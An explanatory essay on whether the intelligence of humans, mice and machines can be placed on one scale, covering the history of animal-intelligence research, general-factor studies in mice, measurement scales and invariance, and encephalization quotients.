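# Can the intelligence of humans, mice and machines be measured on one scale?

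## Why the comparison between humans and mice matters

Almost everyone takes it for granted that humans, who write music and solve equations, are more intelligent than mice. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used this gap to define superintelligence as artificial intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This definition treats the difference between mouse and human intelligence as a distance that could also be measured upward from the most intelligent human. It is much less obvious that such a distance exists than that humans are more intelligent than mice.

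The ordinary judgement that humans are more intelligent than mice combines three questions. The first is whether humans do better than mice at particular tasks. Anyone can settle this for a given task by setting it to both animals, and nobody disputes the result for algebra. The second is whether intelligence is a single quantity that mice also have, but humans have more of. The third, if there is such a quantity, is how much more of it humans have: a little, a hundred times as much, or an excess to which no number applies.

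Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Humans might outperform mice at many tasks because of one large advantage, or because of a dozen unrelated ones, such as hands, speech and years of schooling. And a person can be sure that one wine is better than another without knowing what "four times as good" would mean. Chalmers's definition depends on how much more intelligent one system is than another, and he grants that the argument built on it assumes both that intelligence exists and that it can be compared between systems.

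### From a ladder to a tree

People ranked animals by mind long before anyone tried to measure minds. Aristotle arranged nature on a graded scale now known by its Latin name, *scala naturae*, the ladder of nature. Rocks were at the bottom, followed by plants, invertebrates, other vertebrates, and humans at the top. Many later versions placed angels and God above humans. Nothing could change its rung, and a higher rung meant greater worth as well as greater complexity.

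Darwin's theory should have ended the idea of a ladder of species, but many psychologists kept it as the "phylogenetic scale" (phylogeny is the history of evolutionary descent) and mistook it for a record of progress towards humans. In the 1880s the biologist George Romanes intended *Animal Intelligence* as a reference work where readers could look up the level of intelligence each species reaches, and went through the animal kingdom "in ascending order". Most of the evidence was anecdotal. Romanes knew how weak it was and set rules for using it. He rejected stories with no named source, accepted stories from unknown witnesses only if the action was hard to mistake, and looked for independent reports that agreed.

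Romanes included some remarkable reports about mice. A clergyman reported that mice in an Essex closet heaped builders' plaster against a honey pot until they had a ramp to the rim. Another writer reported that in Iceland, parties of six to ten mice pile berries on a flat piece of dried cow dung, launch it and cross streams on it with their tails in the water, perhaps as rudders. One traveller called the rafts a fabrication, but a later one found two eyewitnesses, and Romanes considered the matter unsettled. But he tested another claim himself. After hearing that rats use their tails to get food out of narrow bottles, he filled two jars with half-set jelly, covered them and left them among rats. By morning each cover had a small hole in it and the jelly had sunk by about the length of a rat's tail. He also conceded that an animal's anatomy matches its mind only very roughly, so a classification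 by mind would look quite unlike the zoologist's.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike rejected all of this in a different book also called *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which reprints work from 1898. He thought the stories were biased before anyone filtered them, because nobody records the hundreds of times dogs get lost, while people repeat the story of the one dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers. Thorndike instead shut a hungry cat in a box about 20 inches long, with food in sight outside and a door that opened if the cat did something simple, such as clawing at a wire loop. He timed the escape and repeated the trial until the time stopped falling. Cat number 12 took 160 seconds on its first trial, 30 on the second, 90 on the third and 7 on the twenty-fourth. Thorndike took this uneven decline to mean that success was gradually stamping in one useful movement, while the useless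 clawing and squeezing died away.

Anybody with a watch could finally check the measurement, but it only recorded how many seconds an animal took to escape. Cat 12 got out about 23 times faster at the end than at the start, but nobody would say it had become 23 times as intelligent. The time also depended on how hard an animal struggled. Thorndike found hungry dogs much less frantic in the boxes than young cats, so a dog could be slow for reasons that had little to do with learning.

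The idea of a ladder persisted as researchers tested more species. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on learning tasks, sorted their performance into "ratlike" and "fishlike", and wrote of what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected in 1969 that no such scale exists. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, recounts their argument that evolution produced a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch and no tip higher than another. Rats did not descend from goldfish, nor humans from mice. Humans and mice share an ancestor that was neither, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. Living animals arranged from fish to human therefore do not represent successive stages of evolution, and the differences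 between them cannot show how intelligence evolved.

The objection removes evolution as a reason for ranking humans above mice. Humans could still have more of some trait, just as a giraffe is taller than a mouse although neither is higher on the evolutionary tree. Macphail, who thinks the criticism is justified, adds that it is reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems. In a 1995 reply to Hodos and Campbell, the psychologist Gary Greenberg went further and defended a modified ladder, in which evolution brings improvement and complexity marks the levels. His view is harder to accept because, as Macphail had already pointed out, two species may acquire their abilities in quite different ways, and it is then not very useful to call them higher and lower grades of one thing. Any ranking of humans above mice has to come from measurements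 of living animals' brains or behavior.

### The two brains

A brain consists of neurons, which carry its signals, and supporting cells called glia. The cortex is the brain's outermost layer, and much of perception, memory and planning depends on it. In a large brain, the cortex is a sheet too big to lie flat inside the skull, so it buckles into ridges and grooves called cortical folds.

The mouse brain has a smooth surface. *Connectomes* puts its weight at 0.4 grams and its neuron count at 75 million, while *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* puts the weight at 0.6 grams. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is usually said to contain 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify that number and that the true count could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. About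 16 billion of these neurons are in the cortex, though this figure is also uncertain. The three studies compiled in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100 per cent or more.

The neocortex, the main part of the cortex in mammals, also makes up a larger share of the brain in humans (80 per cent) than in mice (40 per cent), according to *Of Men and Mice*, a 2018 paper on using mice to study fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. Anatomists divide the cortex into areas that differ in structure and function. Mice have about 20 and humans more than 200. Most of the mouse areas serve the senses and movement, while most of the human ones serve association, which means bringing different kinds of information together.

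Mice have more neurons than humans in the same volume of temporal cortex, the part at the side of the brain. *Of mice and men*, a 2025 comparison of neurons in the two species, reports about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in mice and about 25,700 in humans. Brain size is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons a brain holds.

Even so, the two brains share a basic layout and differ mostly in the amounts and proportions of their parts. Almost every structure and cell type in the mouse brain also occurs in primates, according to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, which rejects the description of primates as "more evolved" or uniformly more intelligent. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* describes the same kind of hierarchy in mice and primates, with connections running forward and back between areas and stronger links between neighbouring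 areas than between distant ones.

Human and mouse brains can be compared by several different ratios. On the figures above, a human brain has about 3,500 times the mass of a mouse's (2,300 times if the mouse brain weighs 0.6 grams), roughly 1,150 times as many neurons, more than ten times as many cortical areas, twice the share of neocortex, and a fifth as many neurons per cubic millimetre. Anatomy alone gives no reason to prefer any one of these ratios as the measure of how much more intelligent humans are.

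### Proxies

All of these figures are candidate proxies for intelligence, which means they are easy to measure and people use them in place of something that is hard to measure. Researchers have tried brain mass, brain mass corrected for body size (the encephalization quotient), the amount of folding in the brain and the number of neurons. Those who study fossils have to rely on proxies because they can't test the behavior of extinct animals.

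A proxy that works in one setting can fail in another. Height, for example, is a fair guide to age among schoolchildren but not among adults. So a proxy for intelligence, such as neuron count, should be checked against behaviour before anyone relies on it. Researchers can do this by measuring the proxy and performance separately in animals that can be tested, and seeing whether the two rise and fall together.

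*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a 2025 paper in a dispute about the minds of extinct animals, describes one such check. If having more neurons improves thinking, individuals with more neurons should tend to do better on tests than others of their species. There is evidence for this in guppies from lines bred for larger or smaller brains. A study of laboratory mice did not find this link. In humans the effect is moderate, but it differs markedly between the sexes and is based on indirect estimates of neuron number.

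The failure to find an effect in mice does not rule out using neuron counts to compare species. Mice of one laboratory strain may be too alike for an effect to show, and the gap between a mouse and a human is far larger than the gap between two mice. But the link between neuron counts and intelligence cannot be assumed to hold everywhere, so the counts alone, 75 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human, do not justify a conclusion about their minds.

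The behaviour used for the check must also be independent. If the ranking of species by behaviour comes from a prior belief that humans belong at the top, a proxy that also puts them there has not been tested. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* touches on this when it calls humans smarter than all other species "at least by our own definition of intelligence".

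### What people mean by intelligence

Which behaviour to check against depends on how one defines intelligence, and the literature offers several working definitions. The oldest is learning. Romanes asked whether each animal learns to make new adjustments, or to change old ones, as a result of its own experience, and he treated such learning as the best available evidence of a mind. The fall in escape times that Thorndike recorded measures something close to this.

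A second family of definitions is based on flexible problem solving. Macphail starts from two features of human intelligence: people can solve an apparently endless range of problems, including many that no earlier generation faced, and they rely heavily on learning and memory to do it. On this view, researchers should look for the same capacity in animals by giving them arbitrary tasks that they would never meet in nature. Many behavioural ecologists, who study animals in the wild, would rather judge animals by how they solve problems in their own habitats. Their examples, as Scientific American reports, include green herons that drop objects into the water to lure fish, a trick that herons in widely separated places discovered independently.

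Researchers in artificial intelligence often prefer to define intelligence more broadly, as the ability to reach goals in many different environments. This definition doesn't refer to brains or learning, so it can apply to a machine as easily as to a mouse. Macphail declined to adopt a formal definition at the outset because it could lead researchers to overlook relevant evidence. Someone who defines intelligence as problem solving, for example, may ignore research on habituation, the way animals stop responding to a harmless stimulus that keeps recurring, but habituation may turn out to be part of how animals solve problems.

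These definitions can rank the same two animals differently. Macphail imagines a psychologist who tests a songbird and a bird of a species that does not sing, and finds no difference between them on a long series of laboratory problems. The songbird can learn songs and the other bird cannot, so the songbird ranks higher if every kind of learning counts. Macphail calls it a tie, because the results suggest that song learning adds nothing to the bird's general capacity. If the songless bird also solved one laboratory problem that the songbird could not, the songbird may still rank higher on kinds of learning, but the other bird would rank higher on general problem solving. If the standard is reaching goals in many environments, the ranking depends on which environments are included, and on whether winning a mate by singing counts as one of them.

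The definitions probably all rank humans above mice, which may be why the comparison feels so safe. But none of them, as they stand, provides a unit for measuring how much the two differ in intelligence.

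## What a common scale of intelligence would require

A common scale scores every species or machine on one measure so that people can compare them. How informative the comparison is depends on the type of scale.

On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so multiples have meaning too. Four kilograms is twice as much as two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

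"Humans are smarter than mice" needs only an ordinal scale. "Humans are much smarter than mice" needs an interval scale, because it compares the gap between the species with some other gap, perhaps the one between two people. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence also needs an interval scale, because it sets two gaps equal. "Ten times smarter" needs a ratio scale, which requires some account of what zero intelligence would be.

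Suppose someone knows only that a human is more intelligent than a mouse, and that a machine is more intelligent than the human. The labels 1, 2 and 3 would record that order for the mouse, human and machine, but so would 1, 2 and 300. The gap between machine and human equals the gap between human and mouse with the first labels, but is 298 times as large with the second. The sizes of these gaps come only from the choice of labels, so they don't measure how far the machine is beyond the human.

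Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's similar distinction between classificatory concepts ("warm"), comparative concepts ("warmer") and quantitative concepts ("20 degrees"). People could tell warmer from colder long before they had thermometers, and they needed a theory of heat before they could say where absolute zero lay. So the lack of a unit for intelligence today does not prove that there will never be one, but someone would still have to develop it.

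### Dominance and weights

Even an ordinal scale is hard to construct, because intelligence involves many tasks and two animals may rank in a different order on different tasks. If A does at least as well as B on every task and better on at least one, A dominates B and ranks above it however much each task counts. If neither dominates the other, the ranking depends on weights, the numbers that set how much each task counts.

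Here is an invented example, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Task | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Foraging in the dark | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Neither species scores higher on all three tasks. The human has the higher total if the tasks count equally, and the mouse does if smell counts for 60 per cent, foraging for 30 per cent and verbal reasoning for 10 per cent. If smell and foraging count equally, the human leads only if verbal reasoning counts for more than about 22 per cent of the total.

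Removing smelling from the list on the grounds that it is not thinking would still leave the mouse ahead at foraging in the dark, so the human would still not dominate. Foraging would have to go too, leaving only the task that humans are best at. There may be good reasons for such a list, but a task should not be excluded just because mice do well on it.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because anyone who uses them assumes that a tenth of a point on one test is worth a tenth of a point on another. Suppose the verbal problems were harder, so that the human scored 0.4 and the mouse 0. The mouse would now lead overall by 0.57 to 0.53, even though the human would still win easily at verbal reasoning and each task would still count for a third.

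*A comprehensive and standardized pipeline for automated profiling of higher cognition* (Daguano Gastaldi, Hindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an average of this kind for real mice. Up to 16 mice live in a cage with drinking bottles behind small doors in its four corners, and the researchers program which corner gives water to which mouse, and when. A mouse may have to learn one corner, switch to the opposite one, drink only within a two-hour window, or visit the corners in order. The researchers combine different kinds of error into a "cognition index", in which going to the wrong corner counts for more than following a rule that no longer holds. They chose these weights because they assumed that a mouse needs some trial and error to drop an old rule.

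The same team also tested mice after killing neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. These mice had a worse index than healthy mice when they had to go round the corners in order. In one of the other tests, however, they followed the outdated rule less often than healthy mice did, so healthy mice as a group did not outperform even brain-damaged mice on every test.

Uneven abilities also lead Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) to reject linear models of machine intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead use a single scale, with weights set by a mathematical rule that favours simple environments.

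### How a general factor assigns weights

Perhaps the weights can be calculated from the test results rather than chosen. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical factor called g, the general factor, captures this tendency. If all the tests draw on one general ability, each could count in proportion to how strongly it reflects that ability.

To find g, researchers give several tests to many individuals of one species. They turn each result into a standard score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the tests have no linear relationship. The most common method, principal components analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for the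 most variation between individuals. A test's loading is its correlation with this sum. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, a study of mice, likens an animal's factor score to an average of its standard scores, with each test weighted by its loading.

Studies usually report the share of the variation that the first factor explains. In human studies it is about 40 per cent, according to Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, the main review of the evidence in animals. The figure is easy to misread. If there are k tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first factor explains

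(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variation. With five tests and a correlation of 0.22, this comes to 38 per cent. With five tests that have nothing to do with one another it is still 20 per cent, and with three such tests it is 33 per cent. A reported share therefore means little until one knows how many tests went into it.

### The evidence from mice

In 2003 the psychologist Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks to look for a general factor. They used a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ as much as possible. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later paper from the group, lists the tasks: associating a signal with something unpleasant, learning to avoid a place, finding a path through a maze, telling odours apart and navigating a space. Each made different demands on the senses and on movement. Mice that did well on one task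 tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 38 per cent of the differences in their performance.

*Assessing Reliability, Heritability and General Cognitive Ability* (Galsworthy, Paya-Cano and colleagues, 2005) followed with two larger studies. The first tested 84 mice in a T-shaped maze, two other mazes and a puzzle box, where a mouse had to dig through sawdust or pull out a cardboard plug to escape from bright light. The second tested 167 more mice and added another water maze, a new object to explore, and a syringe of white chocolate, which a mouse could reach by pulling out the plunger.

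The researchers deliberately varied the rewards. In two earlier experiments, the mice had always worked to escape from water, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.36 or 0.37. In three experiments that used a mixture of motives, it was between 0.12 and 0.22. Some of what looked like general ability in the earlier experiments may have been eagerness to get out of the water.

The first factor explained 41 per cent of the variation among the 84 mice and 23 per cent among the 167. The researchers used four scores in the smaller study and seven in the larger, so unrelated tasks would have given 25 and 14 per cent. The average correlation between scores was 0.21 in the smaller study and 0.07 in the larger. Many of the tasks gave inconsistent results from one trial to the next, which lowers correlations, so the real connection may be stronger.

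Other results are mixed. *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* reports a general factor that explained 41 to 42 per cent of the variance in two groups of 30 mice, with a structure much like that found in an earlier group of 241. But Locurto and colleagues found no general factor in 60 mice in 2003, and *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no significant correlation between any of its tasks. In the striped mice, the first factor explained 20.4 per cent of the variance, and one task did not fit it at all. A general factor in laboratory mice is probably real, but the evidence for it rests on low correlations, and it may not appear in every population.

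The general factor also seems to involve more than physical fitness or boldness. Burkart and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Matzel's group tested 43 mice on the learning tasks and took 21 other measurements, including running speed, balance and grip strength. General activity, sharper senses, stronger muscles and direct measures of fear did not explain the general factor. It did correlate with a tendency to explore, but in a later experiment, anti-anxiety drugs made mice explore more without improving their learning. In other experiments, mice with high factor scores were better at ignoring distractions and at working out the meaning of a new item by exclusion.

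### What the factor may be measuring

Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits general abilities in mice and primates better than a mind made up only of separate specialised skills. Several of the commentaries printed with their review dispute the inference from a general factor to a general ability. Arden and Zietsch expect a g factor in most animal species, whether or not those species have any general intelligence. Most mutations that affect a complicated system are harmful, and one that affects several mental abilities will tend to lower all of them. Some mice would then do worse than others on all the tasks even if each task used a separate skill. Arslan and colleagues make a similar argument, and point out that human test scores also correlate with health and height.

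*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, so its presence does not show how thinking works. Howard Gardner, the psychologist behind the theory of multiple intelligences, objects that IQ tests measure the skills needed at school and largely ignore others, such as musical and social ability. He would rather compare species by each one's own strengths than by how much general intelligence it has.

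In mice, the factor's link with attention and reasoning is some evidence that it reflects more than general health, but poor health could also affect attention. The mutation argument is a more serious problem for using g to weight tasks. If it is right, a high loading may mean only that harmful mutations easily impair performance on the task, which is no reason to give that task more weight when comparing humans with mice.

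### Differences between species

All of these correlations are between individuals of one species. Researchers can also find a factor by comparing the averages of many species, which Burkart and colleagues call G to distinguish it from g. Their main example is a 2011 study by Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland, who collected published reports on 62 primate species. They counted reports of five kinds of behaviour: inventing something new, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single factor explained 65 per cent of the variation. Species that scored higher on this factor also tended to have larger brains and to learn better in laboratory tests.

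Five unrelated measures would have given 20 per cent, so this pattern is much stronger than the one in mice, but it is also uneven. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys made up 96 per cent of the recorded cases of primate tool use in an earlier collection by Reader and Laland. These three groups were still far above the average after a correction for how much each species had been studied. In 2012, Amici and colleagues analysed results from 99 animals of seven primate species on 17 tasks and found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suspect that most of those species were too close in ability for a general factor to show.

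Even if primates share a scale of this kind, it is based on things primates do, often with their hands, and mice have no place on it. Its cause is also uncertain. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a 2009 study of tamarin monkeys, attributes human g to shared mental mechanisms but warns that correlations across primate species may not come from such mechanisms. Arden and Zietsch add that the causes of g and G may be unrelated, and they advise caution about ranking species at all.

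### Why two general factors do not make one scale

Even if mice and humans each have a general factor, that does not settle which species ranks higher. In the invented example, suppose that healthy mice do a little better than sick mice on all three tasks, and that the same holds for humans. Each species then has a g factor. But the average mouse is still better at smell and the average human is still better at verbal reasoning. The two abilities therefore rise together within each species, while the species that is better at one is worse at the other. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

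The two factors would also weight the tasks differently. If every mouse scores 0.1 on verbal reasoning, those scores can't correlate with scores on other tasks, so verbal reasoning gets no loading. Weights taken from mice would therefore cover only smell and foraging, and the mouse leads on both. Weights taken from human tests would probably give verbal reasoning a large share and put the human ahead.

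Pooling the results from mice and humans before looking for a factor does not help much. The largest differences would be between the species, so the first factor would mostly separate mice from humans. Smell would be at one end and verbal reasoning at the other, and the calculation would not determine which end represents more intelligence.

Factor scores from different species also can't be compared directly, because each score shows only how far an individual is above or below the average of its own sample. This is why *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster* compares a factor score to an IQ. The average mouse and the average human would both score zero within their own species, but that doesn't mean they are equally intelligent. Galsworthy and colleagues even standardised the scores of each batch of mice separately before combining them, because the procedures had changed slightly between batches.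 This was sensible for their purpose, but it meant the combined scores could not have shown whether one batch was cleverer on average than another.

### Measurement invariance

To compare the two species, a test needs measurement invariance: it has to measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. The usual way to make this exact is to write an individual's score on a task as

score = a + b × ability + error

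where b is how much the score rises when ability rises by one unit, and a is the score that goes with an ability of zero. Invariance then comes in steps. At the lowest, the same tasks reflect the same underlying ability in both species. If b is also equal for each task, a given difference in ability produces the same difference in score in a mouse as in a human. Only if a is equal as well will a mouse and a human of the same ability get the same score on average, and only then does a gap between the two species' averages show a gap in ability.

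Test scores can be misleading even when comparing close relatives such as rats and mice. In the Morris water maze, an animal swims in a pool and has to learn and remember the location of a platform hidden just below the surface. Mice learn this less easily than rats do, but *Rodent models in neuroscience research* describes a similar experiment in a dry maze, where the difference disappeared. Wild rats often burrow near water and swim a good deal, whereas mice avoid water when they can, so a mouse probably gets a lower score in the pool than a rat with the same spatial memory. Macphail uses the term "contextual variables" for differences in perception, movement, motivation or training that can make a species fail a test for reasons other than intelligence.

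*Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*, by Matzel, Wass and Kolata, treats general intelligence as a trait that evolution has conserved between species. If that is right, tests for mice and tests for humans may measure the same trait. Their scores could still be in different units, as two thermometers can have different markings. Converting one set of scores to the other would require using both tests to measure the same thing, just as matching the thermometers' markings requires putting both in the same water.

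For mice and humans, the equivalent would be a set of tasks that both can attempt, none so hard that every mouse fails or so easy that every human gets full marks. Researchers would have to test many individuals of each species. Galsworthy and colleagues estimate that it takes 194 individuals to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and comparing the whole pattern of loadings between two species would probably take more. The researchers would then check that the tasks have the same loadings in both species. Burkart and colleagues would also want separate evidence in each species that the factor is associated with abilities such as working memory and self-control.

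The values of a would remain the hardest part. If a single task puts mice at a disadvantage, as the pool does, their scores on it stand out from their scores on the other tasks. If every task disadvantages them to a similar degree, perhaps because humans designed them all, no analysis of the scores can distinguish that disadvantage from lower ability. Researchers would have to change the tasks, for example by replacing pictures with odours or water with dry ground, and see whether the gap in scores stays the same. Psychologists have had great trouble making tests that are fair even between human cultures, where everyone taking them belongs to the same species and can be told the rules.

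## Brain mass and body mass

Brain mass is the most obvious proxy for intelligence, because a larger brain has room for more neurons and more connections between them. A human brain is more than 3,000 times as heavy as a mouse's, but several animals have heavier brains than humans. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts an elephant's brain at 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times the mass of a person's. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a sperm whale's can reach 9.2 kilograms, which would make the whale almost seven times as intelligent as a person if brain mass measured intelligence.

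Few researchers accept this. The anthropologist James Rilling wrote that the size of elephant and whale brains "gives us pause" and suggests a need to control for body size. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, quotes the remark as an example of a widespread belief. The reasoning is that a large body needs a large brain to run it. A whale has more muscle to control than a mouse and more skin to receive signals from, so part of its brain may do this work and add nothing to its intelligence.

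The simplest correction is to divide brain mass by body mass. This removes whales and elephants from the top of the list but replaces them with very small animals. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of a human body. In marmosets, small monkeys not known for high intelligence, it makes up about 2.7 per cent, according to BuzzFeed News' *Does (Brain) Size Matter?* (2015). *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives 10 per cent for a shrew, and Carleton University's *brawn over brains* gives nearly 15 per cent for ants. Mice have about the same ratio as humans, so this measure barely distinguishes the two species.

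Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects for size, which favors small animals. Across mammals, brain mass rises with body mass, but more slowly. If it rises as the 3/4 power, an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another has a brain 1,000 times as heavy. The larger animal's ratio of brain mass to body mass is then a tenth of the smaller one's, regardless of what either animal can do.

The psychologist Harry Jerison proposed a correction between these two extremes. The encephalization quotient (EQ) compares an animal's brain with the brain expected in a mammal of the same body mass:

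EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

Here E is brain mass and P is body mass, both in grams, and the denominator is the expected brain mass. An EQ of 2 means a brain twice as heavy as expected. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* gives the reasoning behind EQ: a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain tissue for general functions such as regulating temperature, and any surplus is extra capacity for processing information.

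Humans have by far the highest EQ, about 7, which is one reason the measure became popular. Below humans, the order is odd. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists chimpanzees at 2.2 to 2.5, gorillas at 1.4 to 1.7, foxes at 1.6, guinea pigs at 0.9, and pigs and sheep at 0.6. Gorillas therefore score about the same as foxes, and guinea pigs score higher than pigs. The African elephant, at 1.3, is close to the camel and the squirrel. The best-known anomaly involves gorillas and capuchins. Capuchins are small monkeys of Central and South America whose brains are so large for their bodies that Hartwig (2011) calls them "hyper-encephalized". They have a higher EQ than gorillas but less cognitive ability. Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022) count this mismatch against the measure in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*.

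An animal's EQ can also change without any change in its brain. If a person with a 1,350-gram brain goes from 65 to 80 kilograms, their EQ falls from 7.0 to 6.1. Body mass includes fat, muscle and gut, and nerves supply these tissues to very different degrees (Willemet, 2015, *Conceptual and methodological issues in comparative neuroscience & psychology*).

### The human and the mouse in one formula

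All three measures are versions of one calculation, in which brain mass is divided by body mass raised to some power b. If b is 0, the body drops out and only brain mass is left. If b is 1, the result is the brain-to-body ratio. If b is 2/3, it is Jerison's EQ apart from the constant 0.12, which cancels out when two animals are compared. For the human and the mouse, then:

human-to-mouse ratio = (human brain / mouse brain) / (human body / mouse body)^b

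This example compares a human with a brain of 1,350 grams and a body of 65 kilograms to a mouse with a brain of 0.4 grams and a body of 20 grams. The human's brain is 3,375 times as heavy as the mouse's, and the body is 3,250 times as heavy. At b = 2/3, the body term is 3,250^(2/3), or about 219, and 3,375 divided by 219 is about 15. Jerison's formula gives the same ratio, with an EQ of 7.0 for the human and 0.45 for the mouse. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the higher estimate of 0.6 grams for the mouse's brain.

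| Exponent b | What it amounts to | Ratio, 0.4 g mouse brain | Ratio, 0.6 g mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brain mass alone | 3,375 | 2,250 |
| 2/3 | Jerison's EQ | 15 | 10 |
| 3/4 | EQ with a steeper correction | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | Brain-to-body ratio | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Every row compares the same animals using a different exponent, which the analyst chooses. Changing the exponent from 2/3 to 3/4 halves the human lead, and both values have respectable theories behind them. With an exponent of 1 and the heavier mouse brain, the mouse scores higher than the human.

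The exponent matters this much because human and mouse bodies differ so much in size. Each 0.1 added to b divides the human lead by about 2.2. For two animals of equal weight, the body ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so the exponent makes no difference. Some biologists therefore compare only animals of similar size. *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* (Jaakkola, Bruck and colleagues, 2020) describes a series of studies that compared brain size this way among toothed whales. A person could be compared with a sheep in this way, because their weights are similar, but not with a mouse.

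### Where the exponent comes from

Researchers estimate the exponent from a graph with one point for each species. They plot the logarithm of body mass along the bottom and the logarithm of brain mass up the side. If brain mass follows the rule E = a × P^b, then

log E = log a + b × log P

which is a straight line with slope b. The researchers fit the line that passes closest to the points and read off its slope. Closely related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so two species of mouse do not count as two independent pieces of evidence. Recent studies use an evolutionary tree to allow for this.

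Two theories predict different slopes. If the brain mainly serves the body's surface, its mass should grow in proportion to surface area. An animal twice as long, with the same shape, has four times the surface and eight times the volume, which gives a slope of 2/3. If the energy brain tissue uses limits the brain's size, the slope should be 3/4, because an animal's energy use rises roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4.

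The data have not settled the matter, because the slope depends on which species are plotted. In the 2013 paper, Willemet plots insectivores (including shrews and moles) together with simians (monkeys and apes). Each group has its own line. A single line through both makes the simians with the largest brains seem to have smaller brains than expected, and the insectivores with the smallest brains seem to have larger brains than expected.

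Willemet considers this one of two flaws, each enough to invalidate EQ. If no exponent holds for all mammals, no mammal has an "expected" brain mass. The other flaw is that brains are organized differently in different groups of mammals, so a gram of brain need not function the same way in each. Simians have, on average, about twice as much neocortex as carnivores whose medulla, the part of the brainstem that joins the spinal cord, is the same size. Jaakkola and colleagues add that neurons are packed more densely in some groups than in others. This second objection applies to brain mass alone as much as to EQ.

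The first objection looks different now that Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, have tested whether the line is straight. They used brain and body masses for 1,504 mammal species and found that the points follow a curve even on logarithmic axes. Brain mass rises less steeply with body mass among larger mammals, and the slope is about 44 per cent lower for the largest than for the smallest, so neither 2/3 nor 3/4 describes the slope across all mammals. A single curve for all mammals fitted much better than a separate straight line for each order (rodents, primates, carnivores and so on).

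The curve explains why earlier studies found so many different exponents. Each order of mammals covers only part of the size range, and straight lines fitted to different parts of a curve have different slopes. Orders with heavier animals did have lower slopes, as the curve predicts. Willemet was therefore right that there is no universal exponent, but there may still be an expected brain mass for each body mass, although Jerison's formula does not give it.

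Replacing the straight line with a curve raises the relative brain size of large animals most. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended the analysis to 4,679 species, from insects to whales, and found nearly the same curve throughout. For a sperm whale, their straight-line model predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms, and their curve predicts about 7. The actual brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, which is 65 per cent of the first prediction and slightly more than the second.

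Humans remain unusual after the correction. Venditti and colleagues estimate that brain mass relative to body mass changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as it typically did among mammals. However, it changed almost 21 times as fast on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a relative of the house mouse. These rates describe how fast relative brain mass changed, so a high rate is not evidence of high intelligence.

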